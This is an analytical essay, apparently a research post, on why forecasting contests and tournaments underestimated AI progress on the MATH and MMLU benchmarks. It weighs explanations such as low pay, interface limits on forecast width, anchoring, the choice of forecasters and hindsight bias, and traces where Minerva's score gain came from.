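Reciprocal scoring was another possible way to identify reliable long-range forecasters before the outcomes are known. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts, and within each group, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's views. They may have predicted these well because they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

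On the four AI questions, the group with the better reciprocal scores gave the actual outcomes less than half the probability that the other group did. This counts against using reciprocal scores to decide whose AI forecasts to believe. But this compares only the two groups, and individual superforecasters with high reciprocal scores may have done better on AI than the rest.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

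### Organisers' and participants' explanations

The Forecasting Research Institute measured the errors in the AI forecasts but did not explain them. In its summary, it explained why the simple rules succeeded, but not why the forecasts of AI progress were too low. When it released the full report, it again noted only that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

In 2023, before the benchmark questions resolved, Hadshar warned that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical fields such as AI. The results seem to support that warning, but it only partly explains the low forecasts, because it doesn't identify any mistaken belief about AI and doesn't apply to the experts, who also forecast too low.

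#### Arguments from 2022

The team summaries are useful evidence because the participants wrote them before anyone knew the outcomes. Hadshar collected the main arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. Participants who expected it sooner pointed to impressive recent progress, which some said had been faster than people predicted. Others replied that this gave the recent past too much weight relative to the longer record.

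The teams also disagreed about scaling laws, the regular improvement in language models as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Some participants expected this pattern to hold, while others thought it might break down, in which case advanced AI would need new breakthroughs. Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar argument about MATH in 2021.

Either objection could have led someone to forecast low benchmark scores, but the teams were discussing human-level systems that might be decades away. A participant could doubt that larger models would ever reach that level and still expect them to score 90% on MMLU by 2024. The arguments show that some participants were wary of extrapolating recent progress, but not that this wariness determined the benchmark forecasts.

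#### Recollections of the discussion

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled in a later account that many other superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because someone who followed AI through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated claims, with success always predicted to be about 30 years away.

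McCluskey couldn't persuade most of these people to look closely at the evidence. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI system could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had other, similar doubts that he never got round to describing.

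McCluskey's account gives a possible reason why the superforecasters expected too little from AI on the benchmarks, but he didn't test it. It fits the difference between the groups, since AI specialists would rely less on headlines. However, he was trying to explain the disagreement about AI's long-run impact, and he wrote before the 2024 scores were known. He also based his account on the team discussions he saw himself.

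Participants disagreed about who was poorly informed. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and said the experts seemed to have qualified through some respectable publication on one of the tournament's risks. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of the technology. A biology expert admitted to going along with everyone else on the AI questions. Deference like this would weaken any average across all the experts, but the 2025 figures for AI are based only on the AI specialists.

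#### Time and effort

Several participants said the format discouraged careful work. McCluskey counted 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 and to look at more if possible. He thought the discussions, which lasted nearly three months, had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements about AI.

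One participant, replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast. The participant's team was made up of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and teammates' comments often took more than a week to arrive. By then the participant had forgotten the details. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions, and doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

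A survey after the tournament supports the complaint that some answers were careless. The median superforecaster gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance that transformative AI, which the survey defined as causing growth of that size, would arrive by 2070. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so at least some people gave inconsistent answers. The organisers didn't pay for accuracy in this survey, so participants may have taken more care in the tournament.

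Lack of effort alone does not explain why both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI questions. Hurried participants could err in either direction, unless they relied on something familiar, such as the current score or the belief that AI usually disappoints.

One participant had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before OpenAI published it, and so declined to forecast that benchmark in the tournament. This person had the best evidence about MMLU but could not properly use it or share it with the team. The tournament closed to new forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and more than four months before the score became public.

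## What makes an explanation of a missed forecast specific

### Whether a miss needs explaining

A forecaster with perfect 90% intervals will still see one result in ten fall outside them, so some misses need no explanation beyond chance. In the 2021 contest, two of the four results for June 2022 fell outside. If the crowd's intervals were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance that all four would hold is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. The chance that exactly one would fail is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2%, since any of the four could be the one. That leaves

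1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.2%

for two or more failures.

The questions aren't independent, so the real figure is probably higher. Suppose the MATH and MMLU intervals always fail together, while the other two questions are independent. Both language intervals then fail 10% of the time, and in the remaining 90% there is a 1% chance that the other two both fail. The total chance of two or more misses is therefore 10.9%. Four calibrated intervals produce 0.4 misses on average, so two or more misses can occur at most 20% of the time, however closely the questions are related.

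Whether the double miss is evidence of a mistake also depends on how often overconfident forecasters would produce one. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock, a psychologist who tested political experts for two decades, says that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. If the crowd's intervals were that unreliable, two or more would fail about 35% of the time. That would make the double miss almost seven times as likely from overconfident forecasters as from calibrated ones, or only about three times as likely if the intervals for the two language benchmarks fail together.

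This is moderate evidence that the crowd made a mistake. The evidence is stronger if we also consider how far each result fell from the forecast, because the MATH result was far above the interval.

### How political experts explained their failures

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is about people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He recruited 284 of them and had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

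Tetlock also asked forecasters how they dealt with failed forecasts. Some said that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Others said that the conditions for a fair test had not been met, that an unlikely shock had intervened, or that nobody could have foreseen the outcome. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, lists seven such defences, including bad luck and the claim to have erred on the safe side.

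Any of these defences can be true. For example, Google did publish Minerva's MATH score on the last eligible day. But the experts often claimed near misses for themselves, and Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that almost none of them made the same allowance for other forecasters.

The experts also revised their beliefs too little. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 10% chance, while a rival theory gives it 40%. If the event happens, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, lowers her confidence in the theory to

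(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%.

Tetlock compared the experts' actual revisions with what the theorem prescribed. He called those who interpreted everything through one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas foxes. After a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, the fox would end up about 62% sure of her theory and the hedgehog about 74%. After a correct forecast, LeCompte reports, foxes moved 60% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 80%. So foxes responded about equally to good and bad news, while hedgehogs responded much more to good news. Some hedgehogs became more confident after a wrong forecast.

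These findings may not apply to forecasts of AI benchmarks. Tetlock's experts tended to expect too much change, whereas the benchmark forecasters expected too little. Forecasters who publish reviews of their own misses are also probably more willing than most to admit error.

Defending a theory after a failed prediction can be reasonable. When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Gershman (2019) argues that such a defence can be rational when people have strong reasons to believe the main theory and the added assumption makes the odd observation likely. The Neptune hypothesis could also be tested, because astronomers could point a telescope at the right part of the sky and find nothing. The explanation "it almost happened" usually can't be tested in this way.

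### Four tests for a diagnosis

The following questions are a working standard for judging forecasters' explanations, not an established scale.

1. Does the forecaster identify a particular input or step that was wrong?
2. Does she estimate how much of the miss it accounts for?
3. Does her explanation imply a change of method that someone else could apply?
4. Could the next result prove her wrong?

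The explanation "progress was surprisingly fast" fails all four. It restates the whole miss without explaining any of it. It might lead people to forecast higher scores next time, but it doesn't indicate how much higher, and it would fit any result above the old forecast.

If an explanation doesn't say how large the correction should be, people can easily overcorrect. Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), describes a question about whether Myanmar would hold elections by the end of 2023. After the ruling junta published new election rules, the crowd's probability rose from 35% to 58% in under a month. By December it was close to zero. One forecaster told Hickman that people easily forget how much of the news their earlier forecast had already allowed for.

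A forecaster who writes, "I ignored how quickly scores usually rise on new language benchmarks," has identified a missing input, the base rate. She hasn't said how much it matters, but readers can work that out by adding it to the forecast. If comparable benchmarks gained 20 points in their first year, adding that gain to MATH's starting score of 6.9% would have produced a forecast of 26.9% for June 2022 instead of 12.7%. The omission would then account for 14.2 of the 37.6 points by which the crowd missed, or 38%, and the other 62% would need another explanation.

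Other forecasters could use the same base rate if she listed the benchmarks she counts as comparable. Without that list, they could choose fast-rising or slow-rising benchmarks to get the answer they want. If she also published a numerical forecast based on the list, the next result could count against her. Her statement therefore meets the criteria for input and method, but it needs the list and the forecast to meet the other two.

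In September 2022, Hickman gave Xi Jinping a 72% chance of still leading the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year, while the crowd gave him 94%. She had listed ways he might leave, such as death, retirement or a coup, given each a small probability, and calculated the chance that none would happen. Looking back on the error, she thought that such lists are too easy to extend and that people can't judge very small probabilities well.

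If there were eight independent ways of leaving, each with a 4% chance, the chance of none happening would be 0.96⁸, or 72%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 92%, so overrating unlikely events could explain nearly the whole gap between Hickman and the crowd.

Hickman also faulted herself for treating the possibilities as independent, since Xi couldn't both retire and be deposed. This was a real flaw, but correcting it would have made her forecast worse. If the eight events exclude one another, their probabilities add up to 32%, and the chance that Xi stays falls to 68%, slightly further from the crowd's forecast.

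Others can use her remedy, which is to break a question down in several ways and compare the answers. When she did this for the risk of an AI catastrophe, one breakdown gave 16.1% and another 1.7%.

### Hindsight bias and reasons written in advance

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a voter who gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president in August 2008 and decides after his victory that the chance had been at least 80%. They distinguish three forms of the bias, which are misremembering one's forecast, believing the outcome was inevitable, and believing one could have foreseen it.

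Tetlock's experts misremembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate. Forecasters on Hypermind or Metaculus can look up the numbers they entered, which largely removes that problem. But the number doesn't show why they chose it, so the reasons they give in a retrospective may still be reconstructed after the fact.

Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when people can tell a better story about the outcome, and that surprising events can increase it once someone finds a coherent cause. In the 2021 MATH paper, models scored lower when they wrote out a solution before answering. Suppose a forecaster had written in 2022 that she should have expected MATH scores to jump once models wrote out their working. Her explanation would sound specific and sensible, but she would be blaming herself for missing something that the published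 evidence on MATH had contradicted.

People can also err in the other direction. After failing at something they controlled, they sometimes protect their self-esteem by insisting that nobody could have seen the result coming.

The experimental evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared the judgements of people who knew how an event had turned out with those of people who didn't. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment. One with 890 participants succeeded and two failed. The researchers who succeeded also repeated a related experiment with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Hindsight bias is a good reason to prefer original records, but not to assume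 that every recollection is false.

*For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff's essay on learning from history, explains how relying on memory makes it harder to learn from surprises. Each surprise tests the beliefs behind a forecast, but people who forget how surprised they were underestimate how hard the test was and see little reason to change those beliefs. Warning them about this bias has little effect. Fischhoff suggests arguing that events could have turned out differently and consulting documents from the time, such as the messages that reached commanders at Pearl Harbor before the attack.

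Some benchmark forecasters left documents of this kind, such as the team summaries from the 2022 tournament. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster quoted a question from their notes on the 2021 MMLU forecast: "Why is the max SD so low???" The entry form limited the standard deviation (SD) that forecasters could enter. The note shows that the forecaster had noticed this limit before the result came in, but not that the limit caused the miss.

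Forecasters can be wrong about how they reached a forecast, even when they write down their reasons in advance. Fischhoff describes two decades of research on experts such as radiologists, who sort X-rays of ulcers into benign and malignant. The experts said they weighed the signs in complicated combinations, but simple weighted sums predicted their decisions very well. A saved calculation is therefore better evidence of how a forecast was made than a written argument. Another person can change one input, rerun the calculation and see how much of the miss disappears.

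For forecasters who kept no calculation, Roese and Vohs recommend considering the opposite, which means explaining how other outcomes could have occurred. In one study, doctors instructed to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than doctors who were not. Two or three alternatives are enough, because struggling to think of more can make the actual outcome seem inevitable.

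### Bad luck and overfitted explanations

Some misses have no cause that a forecaster could have acted on. Nonrival's *Learning from forecasts that don't turn out well* gives the example of a coin toss: a forecaster who predicts heads and sees tails has nothing to correct. Judging the forecast only by its outcome, which poker players call "resulting", would lead the forecaster to look for an error anyway.

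A forecaster who looks for an explanation that fits her past misses would probably find one. In statistics, overfitting means fitting an explanation so closely to past cases that it includes their accidents and fails on new ones. Fischhoff compares such a theory to a suit cut for one person in one pose, which no longer fits when he breathes out. His essay also describes how Londoners in the Second World War developed elaborate theories about where German bombers were aiming. When someone later divided the city into small areas and counted the hits in each, the counts matched what random scatter would produce.

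With only four benchmarks, overfitting is very easy. MATH and MMLU went wrong and the other two did not, so any feature that only MATH and MMLU share looks like a possible cause. They both test language, but their names also both begin with M. A yes-or-no feature assigned by coin toss has a one-in-eight chance of separating the two pairs perfectly. If a forecaster considers ten such features, the chance that at least one does so is

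1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

Rapid improvement in language models is a far better explanation than the letter M because of what people know about language models from other sources. The four results alone fit both explanations.

Adding detail also raises the risk that an explanation is wrong. If an account of a miss has five independent links and each is 90% likely to be true, the whole account has only a 59% chance of being right. Yet the longer account may look more specific and more persuasive. The four tests measure how much a forecaster has committed herself to, not whether she is correct, so even a vague explanation like "nobody could have known" can be true.

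Later results can count against the explanation that a forecast missed because of bad luck. If the crowd's 2021 intervals were sound, about nine in ten later results should fall inside intervals made with the same methods. Hypermind's forecasters made new predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it, which Steinhardt treated in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* as evidence of a real mistake.

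## Explanations that blame how the forecasts were collected

In July 2022 Steinhardt asked whether AI progress had been surprising or whether his contest had produced bad forecasts. He thought the forecasts could have suffered because the contest paid little, Hypermind's entry form limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and the participants may not have been skilled enough. He still thought progress was surprising after allowing for these problems.

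### Low pay

Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four deadlines. Steinhardt calculated that, with 60 to 70 participants, this averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each deadline.

The average for 2022 was lower still, because the organisers kept most of the money for later years. Prizes rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. An even split of the 2022 prizes across the contest's six questions gives $500 per question, which is less than $8 each for 65 people, or $3.42 each if all 146 people in the 2022 ranking competed for it. Accurate forecasters could expect more than the average, but few people would spend a day studying language models for so little money.

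The prizes may also have discouraged forecasters from sharing their reasoning. When Lifland posted his forecasts in September 2021, he complained that participants hardly discussed their reasoning. The prize fund was fixed, so anyone who shared a good argument was helping competitors. Lifland linked to his own reasoning anyway. More discussion might not have helped much, though, since the teams in the 2022 tournament exchanged arguments for months and their forecasts were still too low.

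Steinhardt could check the effect of pay because he had also commissioned a forecast from the forecasting team Samotsvety for about $2,500, five times the crowd's 2022 prize money for MATH. He chose the team for its track record and interest in AI, and paid a high hourly rate. Samotsvety had finished first in the 2020 and 2021 seasons of a forecasting platform now called INFER. In 2021 its relative score was −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the second-best team (lower is better).

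Samotsvety forecast what the best MATH score would be in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the team gave about a 25% chance to a higher score by 2026. Because a record can't go down, the team's implied chance of passing 50.3% by June 2022 was at most about 25%, and probably much less. If the team made the forecast in 2021 and spread the 25% evenly over the five years to 2026, the first year would get only 5%.

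The badly paid crowd was more optimistic than Samotsvety. Its median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, so it gave at least a 50% chance to a score above 50.3% by then, even though that left a year less for progress. Scores rose far above both forecasts, so on this question Steinhardt got a worse forecast by paying more and choosing people interested in AI.

### The limit on width

Lifland's contest forecasts provide a second check, because he had a strong record elsewhere, including first place on INFER's overall leaderboard. Steinhardt noted that Lifland had complained about the interface on some questions but not on the question about MATH in 2022, and that the result was even further outside Lifland's forecast than outside the crowd's.

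This check isn't independent of the Samotsvety forecast, because Lifland belongs to Samotsvety. Steinhardt didn't say which members worked on the forecast he commissioned. If Lifland did, both misses partly reflect his beliefs.

Lifland replied that Steinhardt had shown his forecast for a different question, but that his forecast for the right question was "not really more flattering". Lifland said his problem on MATH was the shape of the curve, not the maximum standard deviation, which he had not reached. On Metaculus he could have combined several curves and would probably have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% confident that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

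A bell curve shows why the shape matters. Its 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median. For the MATH result to fall exactly there, a curve centred on the crowd's 12.7% would need a standard deviation of

(50.3 − 12.7) / 1.645 ≈ 23 points.

Such a curve would put about 29% of its probability on scores below zero, which are impossible. So raising the limit on the standard deviation would not have been enough, and the forecaster needs a curve with a long tail on one side.

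Combining two curves provides that tail. Suppose she puts 90% of her belief in a narrow hump around 12.7% and spreads the other 10% evenly over every score from 0% to 100%. The hump contributes almost nothing above 50.3%, and the flat part contributes

0.10 × (100 − 50.3) / 100 ≈ 5%.

The result now falls at the edge of her 90% interval. She would have needed to assign about a 10% probability to having no idea what would happen.

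The limit is a better explanation for MMLU. A bell curve centred on 57.1% needs a standard deviation of only about 6.3 points to put the result of 67.5% at its 95th percentile. Lifland, the forecaster whose notes had questioned the maximum, later gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result if the interface had been less restrictive. He thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

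If his numbers also hold for the crowd, a better form would have had a 40% chance of preventing the miss on MMLU and a 10% chance of preventing the one on MATH. On average, that is half a miss prevented out of two. Without the MMLU miss, the crowd would have missed only one forecast in four, which is common for calibrated forecasters. But the MATH result would still have been very far from the forecast.

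Lifland complained in a post that the limits felt arbitrary, varied between questions and made both his and the crowd's forecasts much too narrow. His LessWrong page (elifland) dates the post to 26 September 2021, before any results were in, so it is unlikely that he invented the complaint to excuse his misses.

However, Lifland's record on Metaculus suggests that the form was only part of the problem. Metaculus let him combine curves, but he still made them too narrow. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he found that too many outcomes of numeric questions fell among the values he had considered least likely, and he concluded that his tails were not long enough on average. His forecasts on yes-or-no questions did not have this problem.

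Someone else who knew the Hypermind interface suggested in a later discussion that the form didn't allow wide spreads, so the published range of roughly 40% to 60% for MATH in 2025 might show how much participants' medians differed, not how uncertain they were. Forecasters can give similar medians even when each is very unsure. If the suggestion is right, the range wasn't a confidence interval, and a result outside it doesn't show overconfidence.

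The limit can explain why forecasters looked too certain, but not why they expected so little progress, because it doesn't affect the medians much. In the example with two curves, the forecaster's interval reaches the actual result while her median stays close to 12.7%. Lifland advised readers of his 2021 forecasts to pay attention mostly to the medians, because he wanted the distributions to be much wider.

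### Displayed scores and old forecasts

In August 2023, someone who had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament suggested two further causes. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The participant recalled that Hypermind plotted the current score on its charts, and was willing to bet that this lowered the forecasts of ignorant participants.

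Anchoring could explain why people who made little effort guessed too low instead of erring in both directions. But the 2022 results only partly fit this explanation, because the forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10 was too high.

Forecasters can also anchor on the current record without a chart. In the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, the Metaculus crowd's median for one benchmark was 58.95, and half its probability lay between 58.94 and 59.01. The result was 60.50. According to an analyst's note on the question, the crowd drifted towards the current record as months passed without new results. After forecasting had closed, a new system beat the record by an amount that was unsurprising given the trend over several years.

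The same analyst wasn't sure, however, why the crowd had underestimated progress so much on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs. The crowd's median forecast was 58.86 and the result was 63.30, with no obvious jump in the trend. Anchoring may well be common, but it doesn't explain every low forecast, and it is easy to call any low forecast "anchored" after the fact.

The participant also asked whether the crowd forecast for June 2023, for which Hypermind accepted predictions until 14 August 2022, still included entries from the previous year that nobody had updated. Outdated entries can't explain the 2022 misses, because everyone had made the forecasts for 2022 within the same two months.

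Old entries remaining in the combined forecast wouldn't explain the 2023 results well either. In 2021, the crowd's median forecast for MATH in June 2023 was 21%. If many of those entries had remained, the combined forecast would have been either low or very spread out. According to Steinhardt, the actual combined forecast was narrower than his own, and the result of 69.6% fell within its range. Still, people may have updated their MATH forecasts after the publicity about Minerva but forgotten to update those for MMLU, where the crowd missed badly again. Hypermind could check this from the dates of the entries.

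### The choice of forecasters

Steinhardt's third doubt was whether the forecasters were skilled enough. The best forecasters might have stayed away, or people used to forecasting geopolitics might have been unable to apply their methods to AI. He rejected this explanation in 2022, partly because of Samotsvety and partly because the crowd had done better than he had. He thought the crowd would also have beaten most specialists, so he reasoned that it probably wasn't missing some obvious specialist skill.

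A year later he reversed the order. He now ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself at the top, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind's forecasters. He suggested that the experts looked so much better than he had expected because those who volunteer to register forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't, and because experts may put more effort into a formal prediction than into a casual remark.

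Both reasons are plausible, but he was comparing forecasts from different times. His low opinion of experts was based on what they said before Minerva. The forecasts he praised in 2023 were all made in the summer and autumn of 2022, when many of the forecasters knew that Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH. His own record shows how much the timing matters. The crowd's MATH numbers surprised him in 2021, but he forecast well in July 2022.

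Steinhardt made those forecasts in a one-hour exercise with his research group, according to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, the 2022 post in which he published them. The group listed considerations, looked up information, made first forecasts, discussed them and revised them. Lack of time therefore seems a poor explanation for bad forecasts in 2022, at least for people who already knew the field.

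The best evidence that the choice of forecasters mattered comes from that same summer, when the Metaculus crowd and Hypermind's forecasters both predicted MMLU performance for June 2023. Only Hypermind's forecast was far too low, even though its forecasters had about four more weeks of information than the Metaculus forecast Steinhardt used. In mid-July, Hypermind's median was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining the methods behind two existing systems, Minerva and Chinchilla, should already give 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters were predicting a lower score for a year later than someone could probably have achieved with known techniques, which suggests that many of them weren't following the research closely.

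The comparison is also evidence against low pay as an explanation, since Metaculus users usually compete for points instead of money. But the two platforms differed in their users, entry forms and displays, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap. It also concerns 2022, not 2021.

Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress in the earlier tournament, even though they had prizes and a more flexible form than Hypermind's. Hypermind's form therefore can't be the general cause of the bias.

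#### Steinhardt's later comment

Steinhardt appears to have changed his mind about the 2021 forecasters more recently. The evidence is a LessWrong comment under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post that Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published on 20 December 2025. Yudkowsky asked whether Open Philanthropy had publicly favoured the view that powerful AI was decades away. One commenter replied that almost everyone had underestimated AI in the 2020s, cited the forecasts Steinhardt commissioned as an example, and guessed that Open Philanthropy had not funded them.

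Steinhardt almost certainly wrote the answer, since it began "My forecasts actually were funded by OP!" He guessed that the main effect of the funding was that he used Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Looking back, he thought the forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions", or hadn't tried hard enough. He warned against treating all superforecasters as alike. He added that he had worked with some very good forecasters who focused on AI, and that progress had surprised them too.

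The public record is consistent with his account of the funding but doesn't prove it. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists a $147,180 contract for forecasts on AI development in March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The money went directly to Hypermind, as the comment suggests, but the page doesn't mention Steinhardt or his contest.

His new criticism is reasonable given Hypermind's second miss on MMLU, which he didn't know about in 2022. It explains the first year less well, because the AI-focused forecasters he mentions, presumably Samotsvety, had expected less progress on MATH than the crowd he was criticising. Using Good Judgment might not have helped either, since superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project also failed to foresee Minerva in 2022.

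#### How selection shapes the answer

People with good forecasting records can still disagree systematically about AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, says that his own group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Both groups had good records on short-run questions, so an organiser looking for good forecasters could have chosen either, and the choice would have changed the forecast.

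In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. An organiser could therefore raise the median forecast by inviting more people with short timelines, without anyone becoming better informed. Someone with long timelines can still predict high scores, though, if they think benchmarks reveal little about human-level ability.

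Sempere also explains how selecting forecasters by their records could favour those who expect little change. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year takes 50 years to occur on average. Until it does, a forecaster who always says 2% has a slightly worse record than one who says almost zero, so anyone choosing between them would prefer the second. Sempere adds that forecasters may have adapted to a period of slow technological change, much as startups adapted to low interest rates.

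This could explain why experienced forecasters underestimate sudden jumps. If it does, they should make the same mistake in other fast-moving fields, but superforecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

### Which explanations hold up

| Explanation | Identifies a particular input or step? | Estimates how much of the miss it explains? | Implies a change others could make? | Could later results count against it? |
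|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay | Yes | No | Yes, pay more | Yes |
| Limit on width | Yes | Yes, for Lifland's forecasts | Yes, allow combined curves | Yes |
| Displayed scores | Yes | No | Yes, hide them | Yes |
| Old forecasts | Yes | No | Yes, discard or update them | Yes |
| Wrong forecasters | Only partly | No | Only with a rule for choosing | Only with such a rule |

Most of these explanations are specific, because people who blame a contest can usually point to a feature of it, but that hasn't made them right. Low pay fits the evidence worst, since the better-paid Samotsvety forecast was lower than the crowd's. The age of the forecasts can't explain the 2022 misses, and it probably can't explain Hypermind's 2023 MATH forecast either.

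The limit on width remains a partial explanation of the MMLU miss. It is the only one of the five explanations whose effect a forecaster estimated, but Lifland's 40% is a judgement he made after the result, not a calculation others could rerun.

In a later comment, Steinhardt blamed the forecasters without separating lack of skill from lack of effort. That explanation is too vague, because the two call for different remedies. A narrower explanation is that Hypermind's participants in 2022 didn't know the recent research well enough. This fits their MMLU forecast for 2023, but it doesn't explain why, in 2021, a machine-learning professor and an AI-focused team also expected too little progress.

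Forecasters may have anchored on a displayed score, and this explanation would be the easiest to test. An organiser could show the current record to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' median forecasts. No one seems to have tried this with the MATH or MMLU questions.

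## Explanations that blame the forecasters' reasoning

Even with a better entry form, forecasters in 2021 would have needed a reason to expect much higher MATH scores. Whether they could have found one depends partly on what raised the record from 6.9% to 50.3%.

### Where Minerva's gain came from

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's researchers started from PaLM, a general language model that the company had trained in three sizes. They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) from mathematical web pages and scientific preprints. Cleaning had often removed the formulas from earlier collections of web text, but Google's collection kept them. The researchers then put four worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write out a solution before giving its answer.

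Finally, they had the model try each problem many times and took the most common final answer. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts and the rest are scattered over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will almost always be the most common.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
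|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The previous record of 6.9% came from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Switching to the largest PaLM model, which is 360 times larger, added 1.9 points. Training on the mathematical text added 24.8 points, and the vote added 16.7. By this accounting, the larger model contributed about 4% of the gain.

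That understates the value of size, for two reasons. GPT-2 had been trained on MATH's own training problems, while PaLM had only the four examples in its prompt. Size and mathematical training also reinforced each other. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7.3 points without the extra training and 19.5 points with it. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the gain between them, though the largest model's score clearly depended on both.

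The effect of writing out step-by-step solutions is harder to isolate, because every model in the table was prompted to do so. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* cites PaLM's results on other tests, where this kind of prompting added about 40 points on GSM8K (a set of school word problems) and roughly 5 to 25 points on the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated in 2021 that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH through size alone. The middle-sized Minerva model passed 40% with about 6 × 10¹⁰, roughly a third as many as GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that MATH needed better methods and not just larger models. Those methods took 15 months to arrive, so anyone who had concluded from this that progress would be slow was wrong about the timing.

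Lewkowycz and colleagues found little sign of leaked test problems, which would have been a more comfortable explanation for the forecasters. They searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 correctly solved problems on which the middle-sized model's attempts agreed most. None of the 250 closest passages contained any of the problems. When they changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the model had solved, its accuracy did not consistently drop.

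### What forecasters could have known in September 2021

When the contest closed to new forecasts, people knew about some of Minerva's ingredients but had not seen them work on competition mathematics.

| Ingredient | What was public by the end of September 2021 |
|---|---|
| A very large model | GPT-3, from 2020; PaLM followed in April 2022 |
| Extra training on specialised text | Good results in programming, by August 2021 |
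| Writing out the working | A test on MATH in which it lowered the score; successful versions followed from about December 2021 |
| Many attempts per problem | Good results in programming; the majority vote followed in March 2022 |

A forecaster who had read the work on programming might have guessed that specialised training and repeated attempts would help in mathematics too. But a computer can run a program to see whether it works, and no such check exists for a written solution to a MATH problem. Taking a vote among the attempts avoids the need for one, but researchers published that idea half a year after the contest closed.

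It would be unfair to blame forecasters for not predicting Minerva, but they can more fairly be criticized for treating 6.9% as a measure of what language models could do when hardly anyone had tried to improve on it. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, under the same conditions as their own model. It scored 19.1% without Google's mathematics training or majority voting.

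This weakens the argument that the crowd was just unlucky that Minerva came out when it did. Even if Google had published after the deadline, a commercially available model could already beat the crowd's forecast of 12.7%, and the record was low partly because nobody had published an attempt with it.

### Easy improvements that nobody had made yet

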